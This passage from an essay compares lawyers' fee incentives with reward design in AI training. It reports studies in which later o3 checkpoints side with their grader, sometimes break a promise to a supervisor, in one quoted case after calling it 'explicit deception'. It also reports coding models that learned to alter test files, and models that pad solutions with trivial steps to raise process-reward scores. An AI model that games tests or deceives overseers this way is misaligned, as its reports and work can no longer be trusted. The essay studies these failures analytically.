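The remedy also resembles sensible management. Rosu and Wang had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same model, and they included models with nothing hidden in them so that training would penalize false alarms. In the best version, half the training used these models, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms.

### Models that follow their grader

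Selection may also produce something closer to a motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to what they believe their grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

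They gave each version new beliefs by training copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and company leaders who preferred double ones. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

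(use of single marks when the grader prefers them) − (use of single marks when the leaders prefer them).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. In an earlier design, when the documents mentioned only one party's wishes, a model often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers therefore gave the two parties conflicting wishes.

They repeated the test with three choices of coding style and with users and European Union law as alternative authorities, which required 36 retrained copies of each saved version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader.

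Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, while the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

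| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after, so the documents didn't cause the cheating. Believing that the grader valued honesty made it stop. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators gave a similar result. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead.

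These results weaken the sceptic's first point. The late version changed its behaviour after learning what the grader would reward, before it had earned any reward for the change, much as a lawyer responds to a new fee agreement. But the results don't refute Turner, who describes a reward optimizer as a system that would give up the task itself for reward. In the promise test, breaking the promise also got the task done, so the late version didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. Its choice of quotation marks is better evidence that it responds to the grader's criteria themselves, because neither kind of mark helps with the task.

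Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. These models had learned to alter the test files. On a style choice, one of them shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For another, the average shift was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

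The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every model trained on results becomes a reward-seeker.

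The variety of the training may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

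An invented example illustrates why. Suppose each rewarded round of training makes a habit 10% stronger, and a model gets 120 rounds. Each habit useful for only one kind of task starts out 100 times as strong as the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If all the rounds involve one kind of task, that task's habit and the general habit grow equally, so the specific one stays ahead. If the rounds are split equally among twelve kinds of task, each specific habit gets 10 rounds and grows about 2.6-fold. The general habit gets all 120 and grows about 93,000-fold, which leaves it about 360 times as strong as each specific habit.

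*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominant. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the usual way to stop an AI from learning a narrow trick. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as more specific habits, which may not be true for an AI too weak to guess what its grader will reward.

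### Contracts with gaps

If selection can stand in for motive, the legal comparison depends mainly on whether rewards have the same kinds of flaws as contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that they do. People write incomplete contracts because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is costly, and because courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify. Developers likewise overlook situations, run out of time, and want things that no available program can score. Flawed rewards are therefore routine, and developers should plan for them as contract lawyers plan for gaps.

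Research in economics shows that rewarding an agent for the tasks that can be measured can draw effort away from those that can't. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, where speed is easy to reward but courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward. The developer may therefore need to reward speed less strongly than would otherwise be best.

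The original result assumes that effort on one task leaves less for another. A model doesn't get tired, but its answers have limited length, and a habit that improves the measured score can directly harm something the score doesn't cover. The warning about rewarding only what is measured therefore still applies without the human motive, although the economists' formulas for the best payment may not.

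Steps are especially easy to overvalue. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. An hourly fee is given for a means to a good result, and so is a reward for steps that look sound. Either can go wrong when an honest supervisor is mistaken about which means work.

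The distortions in lawyers' work can be sorted by what they require. These depend on human motives or circumstances:

- Settling early because other clients pay better. A length penalty can have a similar effect on a model, but the developer chooses its size.
- Refusing a gamble that is good on average, for fear of a bad year.
- Doing too little work because the client keeps most of the gain.
- Accepting only easy cases, or making a strong case look weak to get better terms.

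These need only a flawed measure and pressure to score well:

- Doing more of whatever the measure counts, whether or not it helps.
- Neglecting whatever the measure leaves out.
- Making work look better to its judge than it is.
- Passing a test without doing the task that the test stands for.
- Gambling on complete success when partial success earns nothing.

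## How effort changes with the form of payment

A lawyer on a flat fee may stop work early to take on another client, but a model in training has no such motive. Lawyers may also neglect whatever their fee doesn't measure, and AI rewards share this kind of flaw because they are incomplete measures too. Studies of real lawyers capture both effects, which are often hard to tell apart.

### The same case under two fees

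Kritzer and colleagues asked 371 lawyers on hourly fees and 267 on contingency fees how many hours they had spent on a particular case. Because the cases differed, the researchers used a statistical model with 30 factors, such as the money at stake and the number of documents the other side filed, to estimate how long each type of lawyer would spend on the same case.

On a typical $6,000 case, the contingency lawyer spent about 7 fewer hours than the hourly lawyer, or 22% less time. The researchers found no significant gap on larger cases, though their estimates suggested that contingency lawyers spent more hours on those. They put the cut-off between small and larger cases at $6,000 in one passage and $10,000 in another. Small cases matter because the median money claim in state courts at the time was about $4,500, which is below both figures.

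The gap disappears because contingency lawyers' hours rose faster with the money at stake. The researchers estimate that contingency lawyers spend about 31 more hours on a $40,000 case than on a $10,000 case, while hourly lawyers spend only 23 more. A lawyer who keeps a third of the recovery has good reason to care about its size. Hourly lawyers responded more to other factors, such as their clients' goals and their own liking for polished documents.

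These figures have several weaknesses. The interviews took place about two years after the cases closed, so some of the hours depend on memory, although the lawyers were asked to look at their files first. The researchers also dropped 388 lawyers who did not put a money value on the case. Nearly all the contingency lawyers represented plaintiffs, while 71% of the hourly lawyers represented defendants, and the two sides of a lawsuit need different amounts of work. The gap also does not show whether the contingency lawyers did too little work or the hourly lawyers did too much. In a separate analysis, Kritzer and colleagues found no link between the hours a contingency lawyer worked and the result.

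### Two states that stopped paying by the hour

A change in the law gives a cleaner test, because the same lawyers are then paid differently for the same kind of work. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) studies one such change in North Carolina. Until June 2017, nearly every county that appointed private lawyers for poor defendants paid them by the hour. The state then moved six counties to a flat fee per case. Officials based the fee on the average hours lawyers had spent on each type of case, so expected pay stayed about the same.

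Lee compared the six counties with 74 others that kept the hourly fee, using 165,526 cases from 2015 to 2019, nearly all of them misdemeanours. The estimated effect is

(change in the six counties) − (change in the other 74).

The subtraction removes the effects of statewide changes, such as a new policy on prosecutions. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch, as they did in the two years before it.

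Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours per case and closed cases about 27 days (25%) sooner. They were 36% more likely to close a case on the day they first met the defendant. The conviction rate rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 11%, almost entirely through guilty pleas. The share of defendants sent to jail or prison rose by 4.6 points, a 37% increase because the starting rate was low. Spending on appointed lawyers did not fall.

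The 11% fall in effort is based on self-reported hours, and the switch changed lawyers' reason for reporting them. If lawyers had inflated their hours while the state paid for them, honest reporting after the switch would look like a drop in effort. Lee argues that they had probably under-reported their hours instead, in which case the true fall was larger than 11%. In a state survey, 46% of appointed lawyers said that they claimed fewer hours than they had worked in some cases each month, often to avoid having a judge cut the bill in open court. After the switch, lawyers also became less likely to report round numbers of hours, which suggests more careful records.

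Only six counties made the switch, and officials chose them from the middle of a ranking rather than at random, favouring places with generally good results for defendants and enough lawyers to cope if some left. To check whether chance could explain the results, Lee drew 1,000 random sets of six counties and calculated the effect of a switch that most of them had never made. Few sets showed changes as large as the real ones, especially in incarceration. Two of the six counties left the scheme in early 2019. Lee also excluded the roughly one-tenth of cases in which a judge allowed hourly pay for exceptional work, though including them made little difference. In *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, Lee describes the 2021 paper as an older version, with a new draft in progress.

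South Carolina had made a similar change in November 2012, replacing hourly pay with a fee of $900 per case, about $100 more than the previous average payment. In *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, Schwall (2017) found a much larger fall in reported hours, 48% after controlling for the lawyer, the county and the seriousness of the charge. The study found no significant effect on defendants.

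| | North Carolina | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hours | Down 11% | Down 48% |
| Other signs of effort | Cases closed 25% sooner | About 30% less time in court, in cases that went to court |
| Guilty pleas | Up 4.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Punishment | Incarceration up 37% | No significant change in sentence length |
| Comparison group for results | 74 counties still on hourly fees | Salaried public defenders |

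### Why the two states disagree

The simplest explanation is that South Carolina's lawyers had been inflating their hours. If so, reported hours could fall without harming anyone. A state commission reviewed the bills, but it could catch only figures that looked unreasonable.

Inflated bills cannot fully explain the drop in hours, because time in court also fell. Those hours are harder to invent, since the judge and prosecutor can see whether a lawyer is in the courtroom. Among lawyers who worked under both systems, average time in court fell by 39%, from 1.39 hours per case to 0.85, while time out of court fell by 52%. If time in court reflects real effort reasonably well, most of the drop was a real reduction in work. Some of the lost work may still have been useless to clients, such as hearings on points that never affected a case.

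The two states also differed in what a lawyer stood to gain from doing well. Lee's model of effort helps here. In simplified notation, a lawyer on an hourly fee keeps working until

(1 − *q*)*w* + *qx* = the burden of the next hour.

Here *w* is the pay for another hour, *x* is how much that hour helps the client, and *q*, between 0 and 1, is how much the lawyer cares about the client rather than the money. A flat fee removes the pay term and leaves *qx*. Suppose *w* and *x* are both 1 and the burden of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked. A lawyer with a *q* of 0.9 would work 10% fewer hours under a flat fee than under hourly pay, and one with a *q* of 0.5 would work half as many.

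Schwall adds the prospect of future work. Under South Carolina's hourly system, the courts assigned cases in turn to almost every lawyer in the state and could not stop assigning them to a bad one. The flat fee came with a one-year contract that the state could decline to renew. The term (1 − *q*)*b* therefore replaces the pay term, where *b* is how much another hour improves the lawyer's chance of getting more cases. North Carolina kept its strict rotation, although a county could remove a lawyer who fell below its standards.

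The contracts did not keep hours up. They may still have discouraged lawyers from cutting the hours that affected results, since the public defender's office that assigns the cases is more likely to notice a bad result than a short timesheet. The contracts also changed who did the work, because the state chose lawyers from among the applicants. Schwall's analysis of results does not track individual lawyers, so the selection of better lawyers could have masked the harm from reduced effort.

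The kinds of cases differed too. About four-fifths of South Carolina's flat-fee cases were felonies, on which lawyers had spent many hours. Those lawyers may have had more nonessential work to cut than a lawyer with a minor case in North Carolina.

The last explanation is statistical, and it may be the most important. Schwall collected results from ten counties but could not tell which private lawyers were paid by the state and which by their clients, so the analysis treats them all as if their fee had changed. It estimates that guilty pleas fell by 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2.6. The rise of 4.7 points that Lee found lies outside that range. But if the state was paying in only half of the cases, a true rise of 4.7 points would show up as about 2.4, which is inside it.

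Schwall and Lee both found that lawyers did less when extra work stopped paying, but neither study shows exactly how much less. Schwall's evidence is too noisy to support the study's conclusion that a lawyer's performance does not depend on the payment method. The study also compares hours only before and after the fee changed, with no group that kept the old fee. Lee's study provides better evidence on what happens to clients.

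Averages also hide a difference between male and female lawyers. In Lee's data, men reduced their reported hours by 14%, while the change among women was close to zero and not statistically significant. Lee suggests that the women may have cared more about their clients, which would mean a higher *q* in the model, but did not measure motives directly.

### More cases, less time for each

Lawyers who save time on a flat-fee case can spend it on another. In April 1999, Scotland introduced fixed payments for less serious criminal cases, at £500 for a case in the sheriff courts, which accounted for most of the spending. *In the Interests of Clients or Commerce* (Tata, 2007) reports that the average number of these cases per firm rose by 38%, from 76 in the year before the change to 105 three years later. Fee income per firm rose by 37%.

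Part of that increase came from a fall in the number of active firms, from 749 to 660, which left more work for the remaining firms, rather than from lawyers rushing. Multiplying the number of firms by the cases per firm also gives about 22% more cases overall, which fixed payments alone may not explain. The lawyers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In a telephone survey, 31% said they had less contact with clients because of the change, and 53% said other lawyers did. People tend to be franker about their colleagues than about themselves, so the true figure may be between the two.

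Tata doesn't think these lawyers knowingly sacrificed their clients. An early guilty plea may earn a shorter sentence, while holding out until the day of trial gives the case a chance to collapse, and honest lawyers disagree about which is better. Tata argues that when either choice is defensible, lawyers tend to favour the one that suits them. This could explain how a fee changes the advice of people who sincerely believe they put the client first. The rise in same-day pleas in North Carolina fits this explanation well.

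### Paying for one task and not another

A change in fees rarely affects payment for every part of a job. *Standard fees for legal aid* (Fenn, Gray and Rickman, 2007) examines a change to publicly funded defence in England and Wales that fixed the price of some kinds of work and still paid for others by the amount done. Lawyers did less of the fixed-price work that was hard to monitor and shifted effort towards work that was still paid separately. According to Schwall, they spent less time preparing cases, arguing them and waiting in court.

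The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had predicted this kind of shift in their multitask model of 1991. A two-task example, with invented numbers, shows how it works. A lawyer spends *a* hours preparing a case and *b* hours at hearings. The burden of this work is

½(*a*² + *b*²) + ½*ab*.

The last term is what makes the tasks compete, because each hour at a hearing makes the next hour of preparation more tiring. Suppose that every hour of either task is worth 6 to the lawyer, of which 4.5 is professional pride and 1.5 is pay. The lawyer adds hours until the burden of another one equals its worth, which gives two equations:

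*a* + ½*b* = 6 and *b* + ½*a* = 6.

The solution is 4 hours each of preparation and hearings. If the client now pays a fixed fee for preparation, another hour of it brings the lawyer only the 4.5 of pride. The first equation becomes *a* + ½*b* = 4.5, and the lawyer spends 2 hours on preparation and 5 at hearings. If the client also stops paying by the hour for hearings, the right side of both equations is 4.5 and the lawyer spends 3 hours on each.

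| Work paid by the hour | Preparation | Hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Hearings only | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Neither task | 3 hours | 3 hours |

The last two rows show, surprisingly, that ending hourly pay for hearings increases preparation from 2 hours to 3, although the lawyer earns nothing extra for preparing. If a case is only as strong as the weaker of preparation and hearings, the client does better paying by the hour for neither task than for hearings alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the same reasoning when they advise rewarding a self-driving car less strongly for speed.

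The result depends on preparation and hearings competing for the lawyer's effort. Without the last term in the burden, the lawyer would still cut preparation from 6 hours to 4.5 after the change, but would spend 6 hours at hearings both before and after it. The result also depends on pride, because a lawyer who worked only for money would do no preparation once the pay for it stopped.

### A fixed fee with an escape

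England and Wales still pay fixed fees for much publicly funded immigration work. *How Immigration Legal Aid is Paid* (Summers, 2026), a September report for the Public Law Project, works out what the current contract rewards. It analyses the rules rather than lawyers' behaviour, and many of the organisations it covers are non-profits.

The fee for the early stages of an asylum case is £559. It covers anything from telling a client that an appeal is hopeless to preparing a complex application. If the work would come to more than twice the fee at the official hourly rates, the case "escapes" and the lawyer is paid at those rates instead.

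A lawyer paid a fixed fee of £559 earns £93 an hour by finishing in 6 hours, but only £25 an hour by taking 22. If the hourly rate is £50, a figure chosen for simplicity, the fixed fee is worth the same as hourly pay at about 11 hours. The 23rd hour takes the case over the threshold, where hourly pay replaces the fixed fee, and the payment jumps to £1,150. The contract therefore discourages extra work for most of a case and then strongly encourages it just below the threshold. According to Tata, an earlier analysis of English criminal fees by Fenn, Gray and Rickman suggested that lawyers did concentrate their work around such jumps in payment.

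The government tries to stop lawyers from doing too little. On average, a lawyer's fixed fees may not exceed what the same work would earn at hourly rates by more than 20%. At £50 an hour, a lawyer must record at least 9.3 hours on the average asylum case. But a lawyer can balance a neglected case with a longer one, and the Legal Aid Agency, which pays the fees, checks the hours on only a sample of fixed-fee cases.

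The agency checks every escape claim individually, and lawyers may be in breach of contract if it cuts the total value of their escape claims by more than 10%. Only 4.5% of asylum claims and 20.2% of immigration claims escaped in 2024–25. Few cases may need that much work, or lawyers may avoid the ones that do or stop work before reaching the threshold. Summers thinks the risk of scrutiny partly explains the low rates.

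Raising the fixed fee can reduce what a lawyer is paid. A case escapes the fixed fee, and the lawyer is paid the full value of the work, only if that value is at least twice the fee. With a £500 fee, a case involving £1,100 worth of work escapes, and the lawyer receives £1,100. If the fee rises to £600, the same case no longer escapes, and the lawyer receives £600. An association of immigration lawyers opposed an increase in 2020 for this reason.

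Summers suggests dividing the work into narrower pieces, each with its own price. Advocates in the immigration tribunal already receive a further fee for each extra day of a hearing, so they have less reason to look for short hearings. But more fees mean more administration, which the government fixed prices partly to avoid.

### Putting a price on tokens

Lawyers on flat fees worked fewer hours, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained without a length penalty, wrote longer solutions as training went on. A model begins to behave like those lawyers only when its developer penalizes or limits the tokens it uses.

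At the earlier penalty of 0.0001 points per token, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 points, compared with the 1 point earned for a right answer. The table below shows the effect on three problems, using invented chances of success.

| Problem | Chance of a right answer now | After 1,000 more tokens | Change in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | −0.08 |
| Hard | 40% | 60% | +0.10 |
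| Very hard | 2% | 7% | −0.05 |

Training would favour the extra work only on the hard problem. Stopping early loses little accuracy on the easy problem, but on the very hard one it loses five of every seven right answers the model could have reached. The contingency lawyers in Kritzer's study put less effort into small claims because a third of a small claim is not much money. Here every right answer earns the same reward, and the model saves effort where another token is least likely to produce one.

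The effect of the charge also depends on whether the developer applies it to wrong answers. Suppose a model makes four wrong attempts at a very hard problem, using 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. If the charge applies to them, the rewards are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, which average −0.5. Training then reinforces the two shortest attempts because they score above the average, so the model learns to give up sooner on hard problems, where it most needs to keep trying.

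Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two small reasoning models with a reward based on both correctness and length. Wrong answers earn nothing, and a correct answer earns somewhat less if it is longer than the model's other correct answers to the same problem. When every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, the rewards differ only because of length, so training shortens the answers. When most attempts fail, correctness affects the reward far more than length does. The trained models saved a larger share of tokens on grade-school problems than on competition problems, with little loss of accuracy.

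A token budget works differently. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, told a model how many tokens to use on each problem and trained it with the reward

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × (tokens above or below the target).

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowered the reward by 0.3 points. Each doubling of length raised accuracy by a roughly similar amount, so each extra token helped less than the one before. A single budget for every problem would be wasteful on easy ones and too small for hard ones, like one fixed fee for every asylum case. This reward also penalises a model for finishing early, which no flat fee does. Aggarwal and Welleck trained another version that treats the budget as an upper limit.

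These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics, where a program can check everything the developer wants from the answer. They provide little evidence about work whose quality is only partly checked.

### From unchecked work to checked work

Code is a better test of the multitask model, because it is easy to score whether code passes tests but hard to score how maintainable it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

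Today's models are far more capable, so the 38% figure is out of date. The study also can't show that training moved effort from tidiness to passing tests, because it did not include the same model before training. The model may never have been good at documentation. Lee addresses this problem by comparing lawyers before and after a change in the fee.

The programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closer. The score for the model's tests did not depend on how thorough they were, and ordinary training, unlike MONA, produced easier tests and worse code. As in Fenn's study, the unchecked quality suffered, but for a different reason. Thorough tests lowered the model's score for the code that followed, whereas the English lawyers were simply not paid for some of their work and had better uses for their time.

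If work on one task leaves too few tokens for the other, a larger token budget or a smaller length penalty should help. But if low quality on one task directly raises the score on the other, more tokens will not help, and the developer has to change what the reward measures.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A developer would train copies of one model to write code, with the same reward for passing tests but different penalties per token, including none. Programmers who did not know which copy had written which program would then judge how easy each program was to maintain. If the multitask model is right, maintainability will fall as the penalty rises, even where the share of tests passed hardly changes. A weaker reward for passing tests will also lead the AI to keep more of its earlier good habits, just as ending hourly pay for hearings restored an hour of preparation.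 If maintainability fell just as far with no penalty, competition for effort would not be the cause, and the evidence on lawyers' hours would be a poor guide to it.

The comparison also needs better evidence about lawyers, because data on hours and convictions show that something changed but not which work the lawyers dropped. Experienced lawyers could read case files from before and after a change in payment like North Carolina's, without knowing which fee applied, and record whether anyone had interviewed the witnesses, checked the police evidence or explained the plea to the client. The effects on lawyers and models would look similar if lawyers had mainly dropped work that nobody checks, and models did the same when using more tokens lowered their reward.

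## Whether paying for work produces padding

Reported hours fell by almost half when South Carolina stopped paying appointed lawyers by the hour. Some of the missing hours were probably work that clients needed, but others may have been padding. Suppose a contract review ought to take 10 hours and the client pays for 15. The lawyer may have spent the extra five researching a point that could never affect the contract, which is needless work. The lawyer may have worked 10 hours and written down 15, which is an inflated record. Or the lawyer may have been slow and needed all 15 hours to do the review.

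The client pays the same whether a lawyer inflates the record, does needless work or works slowly, but no single check catches all three. Comparing timesheets with a calendar can expose an inflated record but not needless work, because that work took place. Slow work may involve no bad motive.

### What lawyers admit

Ross (2007) writes in *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?* that most evidence of dishonest billing is anecdotal, apart from a few disbarments and prosecutions. To get firmer evidence, Ross, a law professor at Samford University, surveyed American lawyers in 1991, 1995 and 2007.

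The first survey was answered by 272 lawyers in private practice and 80 in-house lawyers. Parker and Ruschena (2011), in *The Pressures of Billable Hours*, report that 12.3% of those in private practice thought lawyers "frequently" padded their hours and another 38% thought they "occasionally" did. These answers are opinions about other people, but the later surveys also asked lawyers about their own conduct. Trusted Advisor's *Dewey, Cheatham and Howe* gives the percentages.

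| | 1995–96 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had specific knowledge of bill padding | About two-thirds | About two-thirds |
| Had sometimes done needless work to bill more | 40.3% | 54.6% |
| Had billed two clients for the same time | 23% | 34.7% |
| Thought billing two clients for the same time was unethical | 64.7% | 51.8% |

Ross uses "padding" to mean charging for work never done or exaggerating the time spent, so the first row concerns inflated records. The third row does too, because a lawyer who drafts one client's contract on a flight for another client and bills both is charging for the same hour twice.

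The wording of the second row is uncertain. ABA Journal's *Lawyers Admit to Inflating Bills* reports that more than half of the lawyers admitted doing unnecessary work to raise their hours. Sequence Inc.'s *Survey Considers Downside of Time-Based Billing* (2007) reports only that the chance to bill more time had sometimes influenced the work they did. A lawyer who chose the more thorough of two reasonable approaches could agree with the second statement.

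The low response rate is a bigger problem, since only 251 of the 5,000 lawyers Ross wrote to in 2007 replied. The 54.6% is about 137 people, or less than 3% of those contacted. Lawyers who were angry about billing may have been more likely to reply, and lawyers who padded may have been less likely, so the figure could be too high or too low. The rise from 40.3% could also come from a change in who answered.

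Law Department Management Blog's *High rate of bill padding, according to 1996 survey?* points out that the two-thirds figure measures knowledge of padding, not padding itself, and that the published result gives no amounts or dates. If one lawyer in a firm of 50 pads bills and everyone finds out, all 50 can truthfully report knowing about padding, though only 2% of them do it.

More than a hundred lawyers in these surveys admitted to something that reflects badly on them, which shows that padding isn't confined to a few criminals. Such surveys cannot show how common padding is or how much it costs, but they are better evidence of attitudes. Almost half of those who replied in 2007 didn't call it unethical to charge two clients for the same hour, although the American Bar Association condemns the practice. In the 1991 survey, more than 40% of company lawyers thought that replacing hourly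 billing would moderately reduce bills, compared with 9.3% of lawyers in private practice.

### Pressure inside the firm

Parker and Ruschena analysed a better sample from Queensland, Australia, where the official who handles complaints against lawyers invited all 172 firms with at least seven lawyers to take part in an anonymous survey. They used 324 replies from 25 firms. Of these lawyers, 34% had been concerned about a colleague's billing and 23% had seen at least one bill padded for work not done, but only 2% said it happened regularly. The firms had volunteered, so they were probably among the more careful ones. Concern also varied widely between firms, from two where nobody had worries about a colleague's bills to 11 where more than half of the lawyers did.

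An employed lawyer doesn't receive the client's hourly fee, so the motive to pad has to come from how the firm judges its staff. In Queensland, 86% of the lawyers had a target for billable hours, typically about six a day, and 80% said their firm always or mostly considered the amount billed when assessing them. Among partners, 61% said the firm also regularly considered a lawyer's ethical reputation, compared with 33% of the other lawyers.

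A firm could charge its clients flat fees and still promote whoever records the most hours, which would give its lawyers a reason to exaggerate their hours. Parker and Ruschena cite a review by Kritzer, which concluded that a fee arrangement may affect the kind of misconduct lawyers commit without making misconduct more likely. They could not test that conclusion because 91% of the lawyers in their study worked in firms that always or mostly billed by the hour.

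### What the bills show

Bills and timesheets are better evidence of inflated records than surveys, because some entries are impossible. The Iowa Auditor of State questioned about $311,000 in payments to private lawyers who represented poor defendants. Eleven had billed for more than 12 hours in a day, and 13 had wrongly claimed mileage. According to Radio Iowa, the lawyers had claimed 24 hours or more on 50 separate days.

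The Maine Monitor reports that a new billing system in Maine flagged more than 800 days on which court-appointed lawyers might have overbilled. A single firm accounted for 27% of the alerts, and one of its lawyers billed more than 21 hours in a day for work on 40 cases. That is about half an hour per case, so the lawyer could have rounded up 40 small tasks or entered several days' work under one date. Either would make the bill inaccurate, but not necessarily fraudulent.

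A yearly total is harder to interpret. *Analysis of Assigned Counsel Program Highly Compensated Attorneys* (Erie County Comptroller's Office, 2026) reports that the best-paid appointed lawyer in Erie County, New York, received $465,400 in 2024. At the state's standard rate of $158 an hour, that would be about 57 hours a week all year. A determined lawyer could work that much, and some of the money may have been for work done in earlier years.

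These reviews covered people who had already attracted suspicion or passed an alarm threshold, so they don't give a rate for lawyers in general. A 2016 analysis of corporate legal bills covered far more lawyers, drawing on $19.6 billion in fees paid to more than 5,900 firms, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Billing Record Substantiation*. The analysis found that 21% of lawyers rounded their time up to the next half hour or hour. ABA Journal's *Red-flag billing practices chronicled* puts the estimated cost at about $29,000 a year for a partner who bills 2,000 hours. At $600 an hour, that is about 48 hours, or 2.4% of the hours billed.

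If a lawyer records time in tenths of an hour, only about one entry in five should fall on a whole or half hour by chance. A much larger share suggests rounding, though it doesn't show whether the lawyer rounded up or down. The companies that published the analysis sell services to legal departments that want to control their budgets, so they had a reason to emphasise overbilling.

Lawyers commonly add hours to their time sheets, according to work by the legal scholar Lisa Lerman that Parker and Ruschena cite. But partners often cut hours before the client sees the bill. In Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Billing Efficiency and Write Downs* (2023), a survey with 245 respondents, the most common reason partners gave for not recording their own time was that they had been learning an unfamiliar area of law. Clients therefore don't pay for all the slow work that hourly lawyers do. Partners also cut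 hours when associates took too long or needed correcting, and a quarter of the partners thought it extremely important to reduce these cuts.

Needless and slow work are harder to find in records than invented hours, because the lawyers did work the time they recorded. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard (2020), in *Working Hard or Making Work?*, looked for such work in securities fraud class actions, which lawyers bring on behalf of a company's shareholders. They compared the lawyers' hours with the number of entries in each case's court log. Lawyers spent more hours per entry in the cases with the most money at stake, particularly when several firms shared the lead. This doesn't prove that the work was needless, because large cases may need more work behind each filing and several firms have to coordinate. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard conclude that lawyers in at least some of the largest settlements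 received windfalls at the shareholders' expense.

Slow work is the least studied of the three. A good test would give the same job to lawyers on different types of fee and time them. Even then, if those paid by the hour took longer, it might be because slow lawyers prefer hourly fees, as the economists who studied the Dutch auctions predicted, rather than because hourly fees make lawyers slow.

### Adding up step scores

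A developer can study padding more easily than a client can, because the reward formula is known and a computer counts every token. Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model being trained then adds four trivial steps, such as restating a number from the question, that score 0.99 each. Whether the extra steps raise the solution's reward depends on how the formula combines the scores.

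| How the developer combines the scores | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.30 | 7.26 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The sum more than doubles, although the solution is no better. Averaging reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it, because trivial steps dilute the weak step's effect on the average. Under the other two rules, padding either leaves the score unchanged or lowers it slightly. These rules can create the opposite problem, since a model can avoid a low score by leaving out a doubtful step or merging it with a safe one.

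Models do exploit rewards that add up scores for individual steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on maths problems using learned rewards. Some process reward models gave high scores to correct but unnecessary steps, and the models being trained learned to repeat such steps. These models could end up less accurate than models rewarded only for right answers.

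Gao and colleagues propose, among other fixes, capping each step's score and then subtracting the cap. With a cap of 0.8, a step that scores 0.99 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.6 earns −0.2. The solution in the table then earns −0.2 with or without the trivial steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead credits each step with the lowest score from that point on. In its experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately, while training with the lowest score reached accuracy similar to that from training on right answers. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced the remaining reward hacking.

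The small model that Palandye and colleagues trained only on steps is a less clear example. Its reward was the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, and the length penalty began only at one and a half times the reference's length. If the reference has four steps, a model with three good steps out of four scores 0.75. Adding two more steps that count as correct raises the score to 0.83 without triggering the penalty.

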